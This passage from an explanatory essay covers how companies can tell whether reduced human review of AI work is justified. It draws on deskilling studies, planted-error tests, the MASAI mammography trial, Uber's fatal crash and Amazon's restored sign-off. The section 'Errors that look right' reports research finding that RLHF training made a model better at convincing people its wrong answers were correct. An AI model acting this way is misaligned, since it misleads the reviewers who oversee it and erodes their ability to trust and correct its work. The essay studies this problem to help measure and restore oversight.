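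Even if the AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it, because the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

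A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), supports this interpretation. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 millimetres across.

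| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI. Once the AI was removed, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues note that when the doctors' unaided work was measured, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any decline in unaided performance may disappear after doctors stop using AI, as we would expect if they had only become less attentive.

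The Norwegian study could have missed a modest loss of skill, because its margin of error allows for a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors and it didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. There is little other evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, but it studied only six doctors.

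### Learning to code with AI

People who learn their trade with AI may never acquire the skills they need to review its work. Bainbridge raised the same worry about plant operators who had never run the plant by hand.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a programming library none of them had used before. Half the programmers, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors in code, explaining what code does and understanding the concepts behind Trio, all of which matter for reviewing.

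Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

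This experiment measured what people learned in about half an hour, so it is weak evidence on whether an engineer with ten years' experience loses skill by using AI. It also used GPT-4o, a chat model far less capable than today's coding agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people can use them without working out what to ask.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI helps or harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a test without AI. Those who had earlier been given access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile of the other group. Most of the gain remained a week later. The same paper reports a set of trials with 1,222 participants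 in which AI improved people's work at first but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 34th percentile.

In both cases, what people asked for seems to have mattered. Contractor and Reyes found that the gains were concentrated among people who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. In the larger set of trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. These results suggest that a company can't infer a loss of skill from how much its engineers use AI. They don't prove that telling junior engineers to ask for explanations would protect their skill, because people chose their own approach, as they did in Shen and Tamkin's groups.

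Anyone who tests unaided skill also has to make sure that people work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so, and about 25% did in the second pilot, despite stricter instructions. A company that gave its engineers a quiz to take at their desks could measure the AI's ability to find errors instead of theirs.

### Errors that look right

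Errors can also become harder to see when developers train an AI to win people's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes wrong answers more convincing. It compared a model's answers before and after this training. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long texts, chosen so that a computer could check the answers. People recruited from universities and a freelancing site judged whether each answer was correct.

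The paper concludes that the training made the model better at persuading people that its answers were right, beyond any improvement in the answers themselves. It compared how often people accepted wrong answers from the model before and after training, using only problems that both versions got wrong. Otherwise, people might have seemed worse at spotting errors just because the trained model had solved the easy problems and left the hard ones. An engineering team needs the same precaution, because if a new model stops making simple mistakes, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors even if they are as good as before at finding each kind.

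The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, so it shows that training can have this effect but not how strong the effect is in current models. It also doesn't show that the wrong answers were beyond the evaluators' understanding, because the evaluators might have caught more with extra time or by running the code. To establish that the errors were beyond them, researchers would have to give people both time and practice and find that their detection rate still didn't recover.

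To check whether the reviewers or the errors have changed, a company can keep a set of old planted errors and mix them with errors from the current model. If reviewers still catch 80% of the old errors but only 40% of the new ones, they have kept their skill and the work has become harder to judge. Having them write code by hand again might then do little good. The company may instead need to have the AI deliver its work in smaller pieces, bring in specialists who know the subject better, or use tests that don't depend on anyone finding the error by reading.

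## Evidence that would separate the two readings

Planting errors in the AI's work tests whether reviewers can still judge it, but doesn't measure its quality. To explain why review declined, a company also needs to know how many errors the unreviewed outputs contain and how people chose which outputs to stop reviewing.

The table shows what we would expect to see if review fell because the AI had earned trust, because reviewers had lost the ability to evaluate its work, or because they had too much to read.

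| Observation | Earned trust | Lost capacity | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in routine review | Reviewers catch most of them | They miss most | They miss many |
| Planted errors, with a warning and plenty of time | They catch most | They still miss most | They catch most |
| Independent experts check a random sample of unreviewed outputs | They find few errors | Few or many | Few or many |
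| Where review fell most | Where errors are rarest or cheapest | Where the work is hardest to understand | Where volume grew most |
| After a failure or a new model | Review of the affected work rises until new evidence comes in | Review may rise, but it finds few of the errors | Review rises briefly, or at the expense of other work |
| When the evidence of reliability came | Before the cut | Afterwards or never | Afterwards or never |
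| Full review, with enough time, for a random subset | It finds few errors because there are few | It finds few errors even if there are many | It finds many errors if there are many |

A decline in review can have several causes, so a company may see a mixture of these results. Capable reviewers may miss some planted errors in routine review because errors have become rare, which is why the test with a warning matters.

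Existing logs can often show where review fell, when the supporting evidence came and what happened after a failure. These details help show how carefully a company decided to reduce review, but not whether the decision was right. The company may have carelessly bought an AI that was reliable, or relied on a misleading test despite taking care.

### Using two tests together

The company in the earlier example has an AI that is wrong in either 0.5% or 5% of its outputs, and reviewers who catch either 80% or 8% of the errors they see. It could ask independent experts to check 500 randomly chosen outputs that nobody reviewed, and plant 100 errors in the work its reviewers read. On average, the four combinations of error rate and catch rate would give these results.

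| AI's error rate | Reviewers' detection rate | Errors experts find in 500 outputs | Planted errors caught out of 100 | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | 2.5 | 80 | Keep the lower review rate and repeat the tests |
| 0.5% | 8% | 2.5 | 8 | Restore the reviewers' detection rate before the next model arrives |
| 5% | 80% | 25 | 80 | Review more of the work |
| 5% | 8% | 25 | 8 | Use other checks or delegate less until reviewers can catch errors |

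The company needs both tests to judge the AI and its reviewers. If the experts find 2 or 3 errors, the company knows that the AI is reliable, but not whether its reviewers would notice if the AI got worse. Reviewers who catch 80 planted errors have shown that they can find errors, but the company still doesn't know how many there are in the work they never see.

The samples are large enough to tell these particular rates apart. If the company treats 10 or more errors in the experts' sample as a sign of the higher error rate, it will be wrong less than one time in 1,000, whichever rate is true. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors will practically never score as low as those who catch 8%.

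But real error rates can fall in between. If the experts found 5 errors, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 2.3%. That range includes 1.25%, the rate above which review was worth its cost at the earlier prices, so the company would need a larger sample to decide.

If reviewers miss many of the planted errors, the company also has to repeat the test after warning them to expect errors and giving them enough time to check. This helps show whether the reviewers have lost the ability to catch errors or were overloaded the first time.

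### When the tests can mislead

The experts' check assumes the experts find the errors. If they catch only a tenth of them, an AI that is wrong 5% of the time will seem to be wrong 0.5% of the time. The company can estimate what its experts miss by having two of them check the same outputs separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second expert has caught 12 of the 20 errors the first one found, or 60%. If the second expert catches 60% of all errors, the 15 they found imply a total of about 25, of which the two experts together found 23.

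This calculation works only if one expert's misses are unrelated to the other's. If both overlook the same subtle faults, the estimate will be too low. Two experts are less likely to miss the same faults if they have different training, or if one reads the code and the other tries to break it.

The other assumption is that planted errors resemble real ones. Reviewers may catch 80 of 100 misplaced brackets and still miss most of the AI's mistakes about what a customer wanted. Real errors that reviewers missed earlier are better to plant than invented ones, but they include only the kinds that people eventually noticed.

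If the company reviews a random sample of outputs, it can use its ordinary review records to check whether the planted errors were a fair test. Suppose the experts find 25 errors in 500 outputs, and reviewers catch 80 of the 100 planted errors. Another 2,000 randomly chosen outputs should then contain about 100 real errors, and reviewers should find about 80 of them. If they find only 8, they are catching about 8% of real errors. The planted errors may have been much easier to catch, or reviewers may have spotted the test and tried harder during it.

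The tests cost money, and the company must remove every planted error before the work takes effect. But at the earlier prices, restoring the detection rate from 8% to 80% would save $600,000 a month if the AI was wrong 5% of the time, while expert checks of 500 outputs would cost $50,000 even at $100 each.

### Restoring review at random

A company can also find out what review achieves by restoring it for only some outputs. For example, it could take 10,000 low-risk outputs that it would normally release unread, have people review a randomly chosen 5,000 with adequate time, and then count the errors found later in each half.

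If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of errors, the company should eventually see about 250 errors in the unread half and 50 in the reviewed half. If reviewers catch only 8%, it should see about 250 and 230. For an AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time, the figures are 25 and 5 if reviewers catch 80% of errors, and 25 and 23 if they catch 8%. The number of errors in the unread half shows how reliable the AI is, and the percentage difference between the halves shows how well reviewers detect errors.

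This needs no planted errors or outside experts, but the company has to wait for errors to surface and trace each one to the output that caused it. When errors are rare or slow to appear, the company also needs a very large number of outputs. Medical researchers have run a trial like this to test a reduction in human checking.

### A reduction tested by randomised trial

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI support cut the radiologists' reading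 workload by 44%.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other. The higher detection rate alone didn't show that less human reading was safe, because the extra cancers could have included slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, while radiologists missed more of the dangerous ones. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. Interval cancers are an independent check on the trial's outcome because they come to light regardless of how radiologists read the original images.

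Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

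There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), although Lund University's headline was "fewer missed cancer cases". The true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal, which was only to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher.

An 18% increase would mean about 320 more interval cancers for every million women screened, so the trial doesn't rule out some harm. The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant, but sensitivity also rises when screening finds more cancers without preventing any interval cancers. If 93 interval cancers had appeared in both groups, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

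MASAI's evidence for reducing human reading is still much stronger than the evidence most companies have for cutting code review. The trial reduced human reading of the mammograms least likely to show cancer, and the researchers checked for harm along the way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found no sign that screening was detecting fewer cancers. Women were randomly assigned to the new kind of reading, so healthier patients or a change in workload can't explain the result.

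The trial doesn't support removing people altogether, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. It also doesn't show that a second reading is useless by itself, since the remaining radiologist had the software's marks to help. And it didn't test whether radiologists would read as well as before if the software stopped working.

The result also depends on the version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers with only one human reader would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. This looks like an improvement, but a different update could raise that share, so a hospital should recheck the rule whenever the software changes.

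### A reduction without a test

Uber's self-driving car programme used to put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017, the company gave both jobs to the driver. On 18 March 2018, one of its cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

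The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked up about one second before impact. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

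The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software not to brake in an emergency if braking couldn't prevent the crash, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Uber was therefore removing human checks from a car that also had fewer automatic ones.

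Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made the recording task simple enough for one person, and that using one operator let it put more cars on the road. It didn't claim that the cars had become reliable enough to need less supervision. The operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and the NTSB concluded that the change increased the demands on the operator and removed a layer of safety.

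Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Even 50,000 trips without a fatal crash would establish only that such crashes happened on fewer than about one trip in 17,000. And because people were supervising the cars and could take over, the record couldn't show that the cars would be safe with less supervision.

The company could also have checked whether its operators were paying attention. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the recordings they did watch showed 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. If operators used phones in one shift in ten, supervisors who watched 30 randomly chosen shifts would have had a 96% chance of seeing at least one case.

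The crash shows how a company can go from two operators to one without finding out whether the remaining operator is supervising effectively. It doesn't prove that a second operator would have prevented the crash. The NTSB didn't compare crash rates before and after the change, and it named several other contributing factors, including the pedestrian's actions and weak state oversight.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it limited testing to 25 mph on a one-mile loop and again put two people in each car. It also added a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB said the second operator and the monitoring began to address the problems it had found. We would expect a company with well-calibrated trust to restore a check after a failure, and Uber did, but only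 after somebody had died.

### Rules for reducing and restoring checks

Manufacturers decide in advance when to check less and when to go back to checking more. Under ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting goods, inspectors check a random sample from each batch and reject the batch if the sample contains too many defective items. How strictly they inspect depends on the results of recent batches.

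Inspection starts at a normal level. Inspectors may move to *reduced inspection* after about 10 to 15 consecutive batches pass, if production is steady and the person responsible agrees. For a batch of 10,000 items, this typically cuts the sample from 200 to 80. Inspectors return to normal inspection after one rejected batch or an interruption in production. As soon as two batches fail within a run of five at the normal level, they switch to *tightened inspection* until five batches in a row have passed. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, they stop accepting goods until the supplier fixes the problem.

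The rules make it slower to reduce inspection than to restore it. They also never reduce the sample to zero, so inspectors keep collecting evidence about a supplier they trust. A software company could treat a week's outputs from one model on one kind of task as a batch, and return to normal review whenever the model or the task changed. The company would have agreed on the response beforehand, so nobody would have to notice a gradual decline or win an argument about it.

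But rules that reduce inspection after a run of accepted batches assume that inspectors recognise defects. Suppose a batch passes if inspectors find no more than 5 defective items in a sample of 200, which is the standard's normal limit for a target of 1% defective. If 5% of the items are actually defective, the sample will contain 10 defective items on average. Inspectors who catch 80% of them will find 8 on average and reject about four batches in five. Inspectors who catch only 8% will find fewer than one on average and accept practically every batch. After ten such batches, the supplier would probably qualify for reduced inspection. A company that used these rules for AI work would therefore also have to plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch, and stop reducing review if they catch too few.

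### Restored sign-off at Amazon

In March 2026, several news outlets reported that Amazon was adding human checks to AI-assisted changes after a series of outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. One of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

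Amazon said the reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that in the only one involving an AI tool, an engineer followed wrong advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Internal documents complicate this account. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages, and that someone had deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from the later one. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the site.

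NDTV later relayed a Business Insider report of a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems. Engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. If these rules applied to every change to those systems, with or without AI, they could be compatible with Amazon's denial. Amazon would then have restored human review after failures, without necessarily making a judgment about AI.

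Amazon's explanation of the wiki incident also affects how much extra review could help. A second reviewer who reads only the code might approve a change based on outdated advice, because the code does what its author intended. A senior engineer who knows the system might recognise that the advice is wrong. Requiring two reviews doesn't ensure that either reviewer has this knowledge.

Fewer outages after a company adds reviews would not prove that the reviews worked either. Suppose a company averages one serious outage a week, and the outages are unrelated. It will have a week with four or more about once a year by chance. If it adds reviews after that week, outages will probably fall the following week even if the reviews catch nothing.

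A company could test what second reviews achieve by requiring them for a random half of the changes to comparable systems and comparing the failures in each half. It may reasonably want to keep the safeguard on all changes to systems that have just failed, but it could run the test on less critical ones.
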